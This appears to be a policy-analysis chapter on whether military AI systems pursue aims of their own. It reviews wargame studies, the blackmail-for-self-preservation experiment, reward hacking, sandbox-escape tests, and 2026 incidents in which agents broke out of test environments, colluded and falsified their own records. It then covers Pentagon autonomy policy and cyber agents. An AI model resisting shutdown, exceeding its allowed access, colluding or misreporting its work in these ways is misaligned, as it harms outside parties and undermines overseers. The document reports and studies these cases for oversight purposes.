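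In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) defends a more modest version of instrumental convergence. He imagines an agent that always maximises its expected utility, but whose goals we know nothing about. He proves that, on several definitions of power, such an agent is at least as likely to choose a more powerful position as a less powerful one. However, many positions can't be ranked, because the kind of power an agent will choose depends on its goals. It will want the power to prevent the few bad outcomes if it is happy with most outcomes, or the power to bring about the few good ones if it finds most outcomes worthless.

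Tarsney expects the tendency to seek power to be most predictive for agents with a good chance of gaining near-absolute power, which would be useful for almost any goal. It may have relatively little predictive value in a world of many powerful parties, where seeking power is risky. He also suggests that an agent whose values we know nothing about is no more likely to have a basic dislike of seeking power than a basic liking for it. But developers try to train this dislike into their models, so whether a model seeks power depends a lot on whether the training works.

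Thorstad is fairly optimistic about this. He told GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, to imagine being a superintelligent computer whose only aim was to cure cancer as fast as possible, and asked whether it would consider infecting everyone with tumours to speed up the research. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons. This is evidence that a model can describe the proper limits of a goal, but experiments on shutdown and sabotage better show whether models respect such limits when they act.

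Most of this debate is about whether AI could permanently disempower humanity, and Thorstad's doubts are most persuasive there. But he accepts that some misaligned goals may arise and escape detection. Something much smaller than that outcome could worsen a crisis between nuclear states, such as a vessel staying near a rival's coast for a week after it should have left. Tarsney's point about near-absolute power might even apply on this scale, though his proofs don't address it. Until the mission ends, software that controls a vessel's steering, radio and logs has almost complete power over what headquarters learns.

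### Language models in simulated nuclear crises

A strategic motive also requires some skill at strategy, which researchers can test by having language models play wargames. In an early study, Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues (2024) found that several models tended to escalate in simplified conflicts. Payne (2026) ran a longer and more elaborate test in *AI Arms and Influence*. OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers, loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. Each pair of models played six games and each model played itself once, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

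On every turn, both players assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's next move, and then chose a public signal and a private action without seeing the other's current choice. The signal and the action did not have to match. Actions came from a ladder of 30 options, from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Payne numbered the rungs to score the game, but the models saw only descriptions in words. The side that escalated further generally gained territory, and a large enough lead won the game. At the nuclear rungs, there was a 5 to 15 per cent chance of an accident that pushed an action one to three rungs higher, and only the side that had the accident knew the extra escalation was unintended.

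Twelve games had deadlines of 12 to 20 turns, and nine were open-ended with a 40-turn limit. The win-loss records below leave out games between copies of the same model.

| Model | Open-ended games (won–lost) | Deadline games (won–lost) | Games in which it reached the level of tactical nuclear use | All-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6–0 | 2–4 | 86% | Never |
| GPT-5.2 | 0–4 | 6–2 | 64% | Twice, through accidents |
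| Gemini 3 Flash | 1–3 | 3–5 | 79% | Once, by choice |

At least one side reached the level of tactical nuclear use in 95 per cent of the games. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, even when it was losing badly. The mildest action any of them took was to return its forces to their starting positions. Opponents de-escalated only 25 per cent of the time after a nuclear-level action.

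The models played with strategic skill. At low levels of escalation, Claude's actions matched its signals 84 per cent of the time, which built trust. At higher levels, it usually went further than it had signalled. In one game with a deadline, GPT-5.2 spent 18 turns building a reputation for restraint and then ordered several tactical nuclear strikes, which an accident turned into all-out war. Gemini, its opponent, had predicted a conventional mobilisation. (Three of the paper's footnotes describe GPT-5.2 as choosing all-out war, but the main text attributes both cases to accidents.) The models also proposed explanations for each other's conduct from little evidence, which is close to what Hunter and Bowen thought machine learning could not do. Some of these explanations were wrong. For instance, Claude exceeded its signals deliberately, but GPT-5.2 attributed the habit to poor self-control.

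Payne's prompts supplied the models' motives, so none of this shows that the models had motives of their own. In one scenario, he warned them in the briefing that "failure to act preemptively means certain destruction". In another, defeat meant prison or execution for the country's leaders, and he advised that "all options must be considered". One of the two leaders had a profile describing him as unpredictable and cunning, so when Gemini played him and called unpredictability a useful tool, it was partly following that profile. Deceiving a rival player was a permitted move, and Payne could read the private reasoning behind it, which makes it very different from deceiving an overseer. Losing a game also did not threaten the models with shutdown or retraining, so they had nothing of their own to protect.

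The prompts don't fully explain the models' behaviour. Each model played both countries, and Payne found that its style stayed much the same on either side. An earlier study by Payne and Alloui-Cros, covering nearly 32,000 decisions in a simpler game of cooperation and betrayal, found similar differences between the companies' models. In Payne's open-ended games, GPT-5.2 identified that its opponents were exploiting its restraint, but it stayed restrained even as it lost. Payne infers that it put avoiding escalation ahead of winning. He suspects that this came from training in which human raters rewarded harmless-sounding answers, but he can't confirm it without OpenAI's training details.

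If he is right, GPT-5.2 had a preference that did not come from the game's instructions. OpenAI may well have wanted it to have that preference, in which case the developer assigned the goal. Even so, a defence ministry that bought the model would also get some of its developer's preferences, and might not know when the model would abandon them. In Payne's games, it seemed to do so under deadlines. But the deadline games also included the most frightening briefings, and he acknowledges that he can't fully separate the two effects. He also cautions that 21 games are too few for firm statistics, and newer models have since replaced all three.

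A better test for a motive would keep the game's rules but change the briefing. Payne could tell a model that its government would rather lose the territory than use a nuclear weapon. If the model understood this and used one anyway, its orders would no longer explain the escalation.

### Questions to ask about a given system

An analyst can answer many questions about an AI's strategic motives without deciding whether machines have desires. These questions are about the system's design and behaviour, so developers, operators and test engineers can help.

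- **Can it carry out a plan over time?** A launcher detector that examines each picture separately and keeps no memory can't work towards anything from one week to the next. An agent with a memory, a long mission and several tools might.
- **Who set its goals, and how?** The answer should cover the system's training as well as its written orders.
- **Would a shutdown make its task less likely to succeed?** Much depends on whether another system could take over.
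- **Could it do better by changing what people believe?** This matters most when the only evidence about its conduct comes from its own reports.
- **What does it do when someone blocks its usual method?** In a simulation, it might stop, ask for help or find a way round.
- **Does its behaviour change with the wording of its orders?** Payne's results are a good reason to run the same situation with and without a deadline, and with mild and frightening stakes.
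- **Does a goal predict its behaviour better than something simpler?** The analyst should write down both predictions before the test.

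## Judging the evidence that AI systems pursue aims nobody gave them

People cite different things as proof that AI systems have aims of their own, from a story told at a conference to break-ins at real companies. This evidence is easier to judge when ranked by how much it reveals about systems in use. A thought experiment can show that a danger is conceivable. A contrived test, in which researchers push a model towards bad behaviour, can show that a real model is capable of it. A realistic test gives some idea of how often such behaviour happens in ordinary work. An event outside the laboratory proves that it has happened and has affected people who never agreed to take part in a test.

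The ranking is less useful for explaining why a system did something. Nobody controls the conditions of a real incident, so investigators often have to re-run it in the laboratory with one condition changed.

### The drone that killed its operator

In May 2023 Colonel Tucker Hamilton, who ran AI testing for the US Air Force, described a rogue drone at a Royal Aeronautical Society conference in London. In his account, the drone earned points for destroying anti-aircraft missile sites, but a human operator had the final say on each strike and sometimes refused. The drone lost points when the operator refused, so it killed the operator. When its trainers penalised that, it destroyed the communications tower that carried the operator's orders.

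The society's summary presented this as a simulation, and news outlets around the world repeated it. Within days Hamilton said he had misspoken. He said it was a thought experiment from outside the military and the Air Force had never run it, though he still thought the outcome plausible.

The story illustrates a real design error. Trainers who penalise only the misconduct they have thought of leave other kinds unpenalised. But the drone attacks its operator only because the storyteller gave it no reward for obeying. If it earned 10 points either for destroying a site or for respecting a refusal, killing anyone would not raise its score. The storyteller also assumes that the drone knows where refusals come from and what the tower does. An engineer could turn the story into a useful test, but it isn't evidence about how any actual drone behaves.

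### Blackmail at an invented company

The best-known contrived test is "Agentic Misalignment", which Aengus Lynch and colleagues published with Anthropic in June 2025. It covered 16 models from several developers. In the main scenario, the model handled email for a fictional company and had the goal of promoting American industry. The emails showed that an executive was about to shut the model down and replace it, and that he was having an affair. Although nobody had told the models to protect themselves, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash blackmailed him in 96 per cent of runs, GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta in 80 per cent, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79 per cent.

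When the researchers removed both the planned replacement and the conflict between the model's goal and the company's, blackmail almost disappeared. Some models still resorted to blackmail when they were told that their replacement would pursue the same goal. This doesn't fit the simple argument that a system resists shutdown only to get its task done, although the models may not have believed what they were told.

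Critics say the scenario was staged, and CNAS considers this a reasonable objection. The emails included a threat, a deadline and a guilty secret, and the model had few gentler options. Language models learn from a lot of fiction, so the model may simply have been continuing a story. The researchers agree that so many cues are unlikely to occur together in real use. CNAS adds that models have so far misbehaved more severely in experiments than in deployment.

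Claude Opus 4 blackmailed the executive 55 per cent of the time when it wrote in its reasoning that the situation was real, and under 7 per cent of the time when it wrote that it was being tested. This is some evidence against the objection that the model was only playing along with an obvious story, because we would then expect more blackmail when it wrote that it was being tested. The evidence is weak, since what a model writes about its situation may not be what drives its choice.

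A defence ministry can therefore learn almost nothing from the 96 per cent figure about how likely a deployed model is to blackmail someone. The results do show that current training methods don't prevent such behaviour altogether, and a supplier who claims otherwise should have to explain them.

### How training can produce an aim nobody chose

If a model acts against its operators, the cause may be something mundane, such as reward hacking, where a model earns its reward through a loophole. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) gives the example of a boat-racing game from about a decade ago, in which the program scored by hitting targets along the course. The program learned to hit the same targets repeatedly and never finished the race.

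The agent that ran past the coin is an example of goal misgeneralisation, which can happen even when the reward is correct. Lauro Langosco and colleagues, who studied that agent in 2022, also trained one to open chests in a maze, using a key for each chest. Keys were scarce in training, so collecting every key helped the agent open chests. When the researchers made keys plentiful and chests scarce, the agent kept collecting keys it had no use for. A military system that was always short of bandwidth in training might similarly keep acquiring bandwidth after it had enough.

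The boat's developers needed a better scoring rule, while the maze agent's developers needed more varied training mazes. An investigator who confuses the two mechanisms will probably recommend the wrong fix.

*Improving our alignment and security efforts* (Anthropic, 2026) describes an experiment on whether reward hacking can lead to worse behaviour. Researchers deliberately trained a model on 80 environments that rewarded cheating, then put it in simulated versions of that summer's network break-ins. In one simulation, the model attacked an outside company in 38 per cent of runs, while Anthropic recorded no such attacks by any of the eight ordinary models it tested. This is good evidence that rewarding cheating can lead a model to do much more serious things. It doesn't prove that cheating caused the real break-ins, and Anthropic doesn't claim that it was the only cause.

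### Tests in a weakened sandbox

A sandbox is an isolated computing environment that limits what an AI agent can reach. *Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren* (O'Rahilly and Kaviani, 2026) describes Anthropic's Siren test, which gives agents routine jobs in deliberately flawed sandboxes, where something outside the sandbox would help them finish. The instructions may stress urgency, but they never ask or allow the agent to leave. The test has 26 flawed sandboxes and more than 1,700 scenarios, according to *Anthropic 推出 Siren 蜜罐系统* (杨, 2026), an article for the Chinese technology site DoNews.

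Kovacs (2026) reports in *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes* that Mythos 5.2, released in November, was less likely than earlier Anthropic models to escape its sandbox in controlled tests of this kind.

Siren measures whether an agent reaches outside its sandbox or tries to, whether it uses what it finds there, and whether it does so without good reason to think it is allowed. Recent models still reach outside, or try to, in 21 to 32 per cent of scenarios. Anthropic counts the third behaviour as misaligned, and 杨 gives its rate as 25.8 per cent for Mythos 5, 12.7 per cent for Mythos 5.1, and between 0.6 and 1.6 per cent for the newest models. The agent often reaches outside without going on to misuse what it finds, so a buyer who sees only the last of these figures might wrongly assume that it stays inside its sandbox.

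An agent's attempt to reach outside its sandbox is weak evidence of a bad aim, since a human engineer might also try a locked folder. Its behaviour when the rules are clear is better evidence. When Anthropic described the sandbox and its limits and told the agents to stop and report if they lacked access, they reached outside 68 to 96 per cent less often. Most of the behaviour therefore seems to come from a readiness to treat whatever is not forbidden as permitted, which a commander can address. The attempts that continue despite clear rules are more worrying.

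Siren is more realistic than the blackmail test because the jobs are ordinary, but Anthropic still planted the temptation, so the percentages are not accident rates. Evaluation awareness is another reason for caution. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that 43 per cent of transcripts in Anthropic's audits showed signs that it had shaped a choice by Mythos 5.2.

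Researchers can avoid planting anything by using records of normal work. CNAS describes a test of OpenAI's GPT-5 on conversations representative of real use, in which the model sometimes invented citations or claimed to have done things it hadn't, while its reasoning contradicted what it told the user. This is deceptive behaviour under fairly natural conditions, but a model could learn it without any long-term plan, because training rewarded answers that looked finished.

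### The network incidents of 2026

On 21 July 2026, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that models had left an isolated test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had reduced the models' usual refusals because the test measured hacking ability. OpenAI's first explanation was that the models were "hyperfocused" on solving the test and had gone to extreme lengths for a "rather narrow testing goal".

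In August OpenAI gave a more troubling account of the incident, which it called a "warning shot". Many of the agents had tasks that may have had no solution. Instead of giving up, they looked for ways to cheat, found each other through an unauthorised channel, and divided up the work. Most already had the answer they were supposed to find, but they believed the scoring program would also check how they had got it. The program did not check this, so their efforts did not improve their scores.

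Some agents stopped working on their own tasks and began collecting access and information that might be useful to the group. This is close to what the theory of instrumental convergence predicts, but other behaviour fits it less well. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found agents that risked failing their own tasks to run experiments for the others. An agent that cared only about its own score would not do that. OpenAI believes the unauthorised communication came from training in which agents were supposed to work together. If so, it resembles goal misgeneralisation, because the agents kept a habit of helping each other in a setting where it did harm.

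Wijk and Cotra work at METR, which evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, which studies how to control them. They counted roughly 1,200 agents using the channel, of which about 700 joined the attack. The agents recognised that the attack was out of scope and unethical but took part because they thought it would help the group, though a few refused. The investigators spent six days at OpenAI and could not query the main model involved. They had to rely on GPT-5.6 Sol, which had itself taken part, to read most of the records, and acknowledge that it may have made mistakes or misled them.

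OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to check its own tests. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 30 July 2026) reports that the company's models entered the systems of three organisations during capture-the-flag exercises, in which the player has to retrieve a hidden piece of data from a simulated network. The models were told that they had no internet access, but someone had set up the test machines wrongly, which gave them access. Anthropic judged the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, and saw no evidence of a model pursuing a goal of its own.

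Anthropic partly changed its mind in September, after finding a fourth incident and studying the first three more closely. It now described two kinds of misalignment. One was biased reasoning, in which a model interpreted evidence in whatever way let it carry on. The other was recklessness, a willingness to cause harm to finish a narrow task. The company also admitted that it had been too confident in inferring what the models believed from what they wrote. It still found no goals beyond the assigned task and no attempt to escape oversight.

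The original three incidents involved six of the 141,006 runs that Anthropic reviewed, or about one in 23,500. But this doesn't mean the behaviour is rare when a model has the opportunity. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, deliberately allowed internet access in its own test of Mythos 5. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations in 9 of 43 runs. The institute identified 19 out-of-scope events in all, two of them involving GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI says the instructions had named several systems as off limits.

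### A stray missile, or a goal pursued past known limits

Sam Biddle, in The Intercept's "AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War" (September 2026), likens these incidents to a missile veering off course. On this reading, the models malfunctioned, and talk of aims distracts from the companies that built and launched them. Anthropic's incidents give this reading some support. The company told its models they had no internet access when they did, and in one exercise the fictional target shared its name with a real company. These errors could explain why the models hit the wrong target, just as wrong coordinates could for a missile.

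The other reading is that the models pursued a goal past limits they knew about. The OpenAI incident fits this reading better. The agents registered that they were off course, recruited other agents and spent days working around obstacles, none of which a stray missile does. They also put enormous effort into getting round an instruction about which method to use.

Both readings predict a break-in, so another one wouldn't show which is correct. Investigators have to change the situation and see whether the behaviour changes with it.

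- **Make it plain that the target is real and off limits.** A model misled by its instructions should stop. Anthropic re-ran parts of its incidents with the evidence edited. When researchers added clues that an attack was unauthorised, Claude Opus 4.7 went ahead much less often. Mythos 5 mostly carried on as the evidence became clearer, even though it acknowledged possible harm more often. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.
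- **Block the action.** A malfunctioning machine has no reason to look for another route. In a small number of re-runs with a monitor that refused dangerous steps, Opus 4.7 generally gave up attacking the real target. Mythos 5 often tried something similar and was refused again.
- **Offer an honest way to succeed.** If the models were chasing a passing score, they should misbehave mainly where they can't earn one honestly. Before the incident, OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, or 22 per cent. Those tasks made up 93 per cent of the ones that agents discussed on the unauthorised channel. However, agents with impossible tasks may also have kept working for longer, which would have given them more time to find the channel. A cleaner experiment would give full marks for correctly reporting that a task is impossible, and check whether the break-ins stop.

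On this evidence, the missile comparison works reasonably well for Opus 4.7, which mistook a real company for part of the exercise and tended to stop when corrected, but badly for Mythos 5 and most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face. Their goal was still only to finish a test or make it look finished, and nothing in the published accounts suggests a wider one.

It is less clear whether this amounts to a strategic motive, which also requires a system to take account of how people will react. Anthropic found no attempt to conceal evidence. Some of OpenAI's agents did try to falsify the records of their own actions, and Wijk and colleagues found small-scale falsification in about 7 per cent of the transcripts they examined. In the cases they saw, the agents' stated purpose was to fool the scoring program rather than people. That falls just short of the definition, but the same records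 would also mislead a human investigator who relied on them.

In the blackmail test, Claude Opus 4 behaved worse when it wrote that the situation was real. But when Anthropic later built a simulation based on the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 took severely harmful actions in 82 per cent of runs, always after writing that the systems or the people in them were fake. The difference may arise because a model that suspects a test of its ethics behaves well, while a model that believes it is in a hacking exercise thinks harm is allowed. Mythos 5 was also right that the scenario was a simulation, so Anthropic can't say with confidence how the result carries over to the real world.

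### Evidence from military settings

Almost none of this research involved military work. CNAS reports only limited research into whether military and national security settings make misaligned behaviour more or less likely, but it suspects they make it more likely. War produces situations unlike those in training, and enemies try to create more of them. Armed forces also need systems that keep secrets and deceive an enemy without deceiving their own side. Models also learn from many stories in which a military AI turns on its operators. These reasons are plausible, but researchers have yet to measure their effects. Payne's wargames come closest to a military test, but his instructions supplied the motives. Human haste and a chatbot's error are enough to explain the Chinese ship incident.

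Governments also depend heavily on the developers for the available evidence. The Intercept reports that, under Pentagon contracts, AI companies were to provide "risk forecasting, and threat ideation exercises" about dangers their own products might pose. Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former OpenAI safety engineer, disputed the contracts' premise that the companies are good at this, citing their own recent disclosures.

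Anthropic's and OpenAI's reassurances about ordinary customers may not apply to armed forces. Anthropic thinks the behaviour in its incidents is unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody tells the model to carry out a cyberattack, but a military cyber unit might give that instruction every day. OpenAI found that the instructions and software it uses for ChatGPT could reduce its models' tendency to compromise infrastructure more than a hundredfold. A unit that wants a model for offensive work would probably have to change some of those instructions, and would then need to measure the tendency again.

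## Estimating how much autonomy military demand will give the system

The harm a misaligned military system can do depends partly on its autonomy, meaning the range of things it may do without a person's approval. Autonomy is separate from capability, since a navy can buy software able to run a ship for three months and still require approval for every change of course. An analyst writing about a rivalry several years from now has to forecast this range, starting with the practical reasons commanders have for widening it.

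### Why commanders delegate to machines

The oldest reason for giving weapons autonomy is reaction time. A ship's radar mounted 20 metres above the sea can't detect a missile flying at a height of five metres until it is about 28 kilometres away. The missile then arrives in roughly 90 seconds if it travels at 300 metres a second, or about 30 seconds at 900 metres a second. A crew that needs a minute to identify the missile and get permission to fire can stop the slower one but not the faster one. During the Cold War, navies therefore fitted ships with guns such as the American Phalanx, which finds and shoots at incoming missiles by itself once the crew switches it to automatic.

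Few military decisions have a deadline that short, and some of those deadlines exist because a rival has automated. If each side speeds up because the other has, both have less time to think without gaining an advantage.

Jamming also creates demand for autonomy. A drone that depends on a radio link to its pilot is useless once the enemy jams that link, so both armies in Ukraine have used software that holds on to a target the pilot has chosen and steers the last stretch alone. Kateryna Bondar, of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, reported in 2025 that autonomous navigation raised the success rate of Ukrainian drones from 10–20 per cent to 70–80 per cent. But both armies also fly drones controlled through a long fibre-optic cable, which the enemy cannot jam, so the pilot stays in control to the end. Lost communications lead to autonomy mainly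 where armed forces have no good way to keep the link, such as under water or deep inside an enemy's computer network.

Machines produce more decisions than people can review, and this pressure towards autonomy affects more systems than any other, including many that never fire anything. Suppose a targeting system makes 120 recommendations an hour and an officer needs three minutes to check each one properly. Checking an hour of output then takes 360 minutes, so the headquarters needs six officers doing nothing else, or 18 to cover a full day in eight-hour shifts. A single officer would have 30 seconds for each recommendation. If an upgrade raises the output to 600 an hour, the headquarters needs 30 officers at a time, and a single officer would have six seconds for each recommendation.

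A commander who can't find enough officers might let the system act alone on the recommendations it rates as most certain. If those make up 80 per cent of the original 120, people have only 24 left to check, which takes 72 minutes of work that two officers can manage. This arrangement is reasonable if the certainty ratings are accurate, but bad if the system has aims of its own, because its ratings now determine which of its actions people check.

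Something like the 30-second review may already have happened. In April 2024 Yuval Abraham reported in +972 Magazine, from interviews with Israeli intelligence officers, that some spent about 20 seconds on each person a system called Lavender had marked as a militant before approving a strike. The Israeli military denied using AI to identify militants and described Lavender as a database for cross-checking intelligence. In September 2026 American witnesses told Congress that AI leaves people less time to intervene and that human approval may not be enough to keep control (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*).

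### Tool AI and agent AI

In 2012 Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, suggested that people could avoid much of the danger from advanced AI by building it as a tool instead of an agent. His example was Google Maps, which works out a good route and displays it, leaving the driver to decide whether to follow it. An agent would do the same calculation and then carry out the result. Karnofsky thought that even a very capable AI could work like the map, and he criticised researchers on AI risk for neglecting this option. (His "tool" is narrower than the tool assumption. A self-driving car with no aim except the passenger's destination is an agent in his sense, but an analyst could still treat it as a tool.)

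In "Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs" (2016), Gwern Branwen argued that AI tools whose outputs a person must approve would give way to agents. Having a person read and approve every output is slow and expensive, so whoever removes that step gains an advantage that competitors have to match. Branwen also expected agents to become more intelligent than tools, because a system that can choose which data to look at, which experiments to run and how to use its computing time will learn more than one that waits for a person to supply data.

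The economic part of the argument is most convincing where rivals compete constantly and quickly learn who won. A trading firm that asks a person to approve each trade will see the losses within weeks. An army at peace may go decades without learning whether keeping people in charge would make it lose a war, so it acts on possibly mistaken beliefs about its rival's progress. People also sometimes have information the machine lacks, as with the 1979 training tape, and removing them would have made that warning system faster but less reliable.

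Military practice partly supports Branwen's argument. Ukraine's drones went from remote control to partial autonomy within about two years of intense fighting, as the argument predicts under constant competition. But navies have had automatic defensive guns for more than forty years without letting machines decide when to open fire on another country's ships.

### The Pentagon's January 2026 strategy

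The Department of War (2026) issued a strategy on 9 January that covers both tools and agents. (The Department of Defense has also used this name since September 2025.) Its seven lead projects include GenAI.mil, Agent Network, Enterprise Agents and Swarm Forge. GenAI.mil gives commercial AI models to three million military and civilian staff. Agent Network develops AI agents for managing battles, "from campaign planning to kill chain execution" (the kill chain is the series of steps from finding a target to striking it). Enterprise Agents develops agents for administrative work. Swarm Forge pairs elite units with technology companies to test new ways of fighting with and against AI.

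Hegseth also wants the military to adopt AI faster, with new models in service within 30 days of their public release. He requires staff to remove "blockers" in areas including testing and certification, and he gives a board that meets monthly the power to waive any requirement not set by statute. Military exercises that make no meaningful use of AI may lose funding.

In the most quoted passage, Hegseth writes that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". He doesn't define alignment. To an AI researcher, the sentence looks like a decision to field systems that may pursue the wrong objective, but he may have meant agreement between offices. NPR's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) reports that he used almost the same words in a speech at SpaceX that month, just after complaining about slow staffing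 and committee cycles. The sentence is therefore weak evidence. The 30-day target and the waiver board are better evidence, because they put pressure on testing whatever he meant.

The Autonomous Warfare Command, which Hegseth announced in September to bring the military's scattered drone programmes together, will add to the demand. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reports that its planners want it to reach initial capability by 1 October 2027. Congress must authorise a new command of this type, but the planners wrote that Hegseth could delegate his existing powers if legislation doesn't pass. The command's approved mission stresses large numbers of cheap unmanned systems. A force with a thousand drones and fifty operators has to let the drones do much on their own, even if nobody set out to make them autonomous.

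### NSPM-11 and Directive 3000.09

American policy on autonomous weapons is based on *DoDD 3000.09*, a directive that the Department of Defense first issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023. The 2023 version requires designers to let the people in charge of a weapon exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment", and it requires rigorous testing. It doesn't require a human to approve every strike, though people often describe it that way. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* treats "appropriate" as a flexible term, so the right level can vary with the weapon and the situation.

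The directive has three levels of autonomy. *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) compares them with the looser terms human "in the loop" and "on the loop". With a semi-autonomous weapon, an operator selects the targets. An operator-supervised weapon selects its own targets while someone watches and can stop it. A fully autonomous weapon selects targets without further human involvement. Weapons that select their own targets generally need extra approval from senior officials, but exceptions include defending ships and bases against sudden attack.

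Some of the systems most relevant to stability fall outside these rules. The directive doesn't apply to autonomous capabilities in cyberspace, or to systems that are not weapons. It wouldn't cover the surveillance vessel that hid its steering fault if that vessel carried no weapons. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* proposes closing part of this gap by treating the software that selects targets and decides when to strike as a weapon system in its own right.

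In the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), signed on 5 June, President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days, by 3 September, and to review it every year. The Pentagon does not appear to have published a new version by early December, though it may have issued one without announcing it. For now, an analyst has to work from the 2023 text and should check for a replacement before publishing.

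In NSPM-11, Trump also ordered faster adoption of AI in general, but he required AI systems to be "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable". The memorandum defines steerability as the ability to shape a system's internal behaviour so that it pursues given objectives, which is close to what researchers mean by alignment. Trump also asked for standard testing methods within 120 days and plans for an AI test range.

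A week after Trump signed the memorandum, Senator Gallego (2026) wrote to Hegseth about the risk that a rapid rewrite would shorten testing or limit commanders' ability to use their own judgement, and asked what the Pentagon would do about it.

The way the Pentagon applies its existing rules gives his worry some support. For a report in October 2026, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's audit agency, surveyed officials from ten military AI projects. Six had identified risks in using their systems operationally, according to NPR, and three did not know whether anyone would monitor the systems continuously once they were in use. The division that helps staff apply the Pentagon's responsible-AI guidelines had filled three of its ten posts. Ten projects out of more than 300 is a small sample, and some were at an early stage, but a separate GAO audit found a similar shortage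 of oversight staff. Defense News' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* reports that the Pentagon's independent testing office was overseeing only 15 of roughly 110 programmes on one fast-track buying route.

### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

In the January strategy, Hegseth also ordered officials to put "any lawful use" terms into all contracts for AI services within 180 days. Anthropic's terms with the Pentagon ruled out using its Claude models for fully autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance within the United States. The company rejected contract changes that would have removed these safeguards. In February and March, the Pentagon responded with what Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* calls "unprecedented coercive actions". Hegseth declared the company a supply-chain risk, a designation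 usually associated with foreign adversaries, and Anthropic went to court.

Pentagon officials said they had no plans for either use, and that a private company should not decide which lawful operations the armed forces may carry out. Voters can remove a government that misuses a weapon, but not a company's executives. Another worry is that a supplier might restrict a model during an operation that depends on it. Trump later addressed this in NSPM-11, which requires agencies to ensure that no company can disable or materially change a system they rely on without the government's approval.

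Anthropic's case was mainly about reliability and the limits of existing law. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, said in February that current models were not reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons, though he accepted that such weapons might one day matter for national defence. He offered to work with the Pentagon on improving reliability. On surveillance, he argued that the law had not caught up with AI's ability to combine scattered, individually harmless data into a picture of someone's life. On this view, a supplier is entitled to refuse to sell its product for a use it thinks is unsafe.

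The underlying disagreement between the government and the company was over who judges when a model is good enough for the job. Their arguments mostly address different questions. A government entitled to choose its weapons can still choose one that doesn't work, and a company can correctly identify its model's flaws without having any authority to decide military policy.

Suppliers' restrictions may not last, which matters for forecasts of autonomy. NSPM-11 requires agencies, as far as the law permits, to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against its policies, though agencies can grant waivers of up to a year. The rule against remote disabling also affects the claim that people can always withdraw the system. It protects the armed forces from a supplier's veto, but a developer who discovers a dangerous flaw needs the government's agreement before switching the system off.

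### The Army's cyber agents

Few public plans go as far towards autonomy as ECHOTRIBBLE, the US Army's programme for AI agents that attack computer networks. *The Army Wants to Sic AI Agents on Its Enemies* (Biddle, 2026) reports on a question-and-answer document for contractors, obtained by Biddle, which describes offensive missions as the main focus. The agents would navigate a network, identify targets and "neutralize" them, which could mean disabling a threat temporarily or permanently, or deleting it.

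According to public records reported in *US Army picks a bid for ECHOTRIBBLE* (Stanciuc, 2026), the tool "must operate with minimal human oversight" and work in networks including air-gapped ones, which have no outside connection. In an example on the Army's slides, the software starts on one laptop, searches the local network for more machines, and produces a version of itself for each of the three it finds: a Windows PC, an Apple desktop and an iPad. Companies submitted 65 proposals, and an assessment team chose one on 8 October. The slides gave a prototype delivery date of around 23 November.

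All three pressures towards autonomy apply here. Software defences can react in seconds, an agent inside an air-gapped network can't ask for permission, and an agent that examines thousands of files and devices makes far more choices than an officer could check. The directive also excludes cyberspace, which removes one layer of review. David Krueger, a professor of machine learning at the University of Montreal, told Biddle that giving autonomous AI a mandate to neutralise threats is "incredibly dangerous", because AI systems have knowingly attacked unintended targets. Krueger founded an organisation that campaigns for a moratorium on AI development, but the network incidents of 2026 support his warning.

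Withdrawing an agent would also be difficult. If it has copied itself to four devices in a network nobody can reach, headquarters can't recall it, so any limit has to be in the software before launch. The Army could include an expiry date or a fixed list of permitted devices, and the winning design may well do so, but a rival that finds the copies will not know what limits they have.

### Chinese military practice

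China's armed forces, the People's Liberation Army (PLA), publish much less about their plans. Xi Jinping called for faster development of unmanned, intelligent combat capabilities at the Communist Party's congress in 2022. In *Harnessed Lightning* (2021), Ryan Fedasiuk, Jennifer Melot and Ben Murphy of Georgetown University examined 343 PLA contracts for AI equipment from 2020 and found that autonomous vehicles made up the largest group. In October 2025 Reuters reported on Chinese patents and purchasing notices for drone swarms and robot dogs. It also described a vehicle from the state-owned arms maker Norinco that ran on a DeepSeek model and could reportedly carry out combat-support work by itself. Reuters could not establish that all of these products existed, and patents and trade-fair models are weak evidence of what soldiers use.

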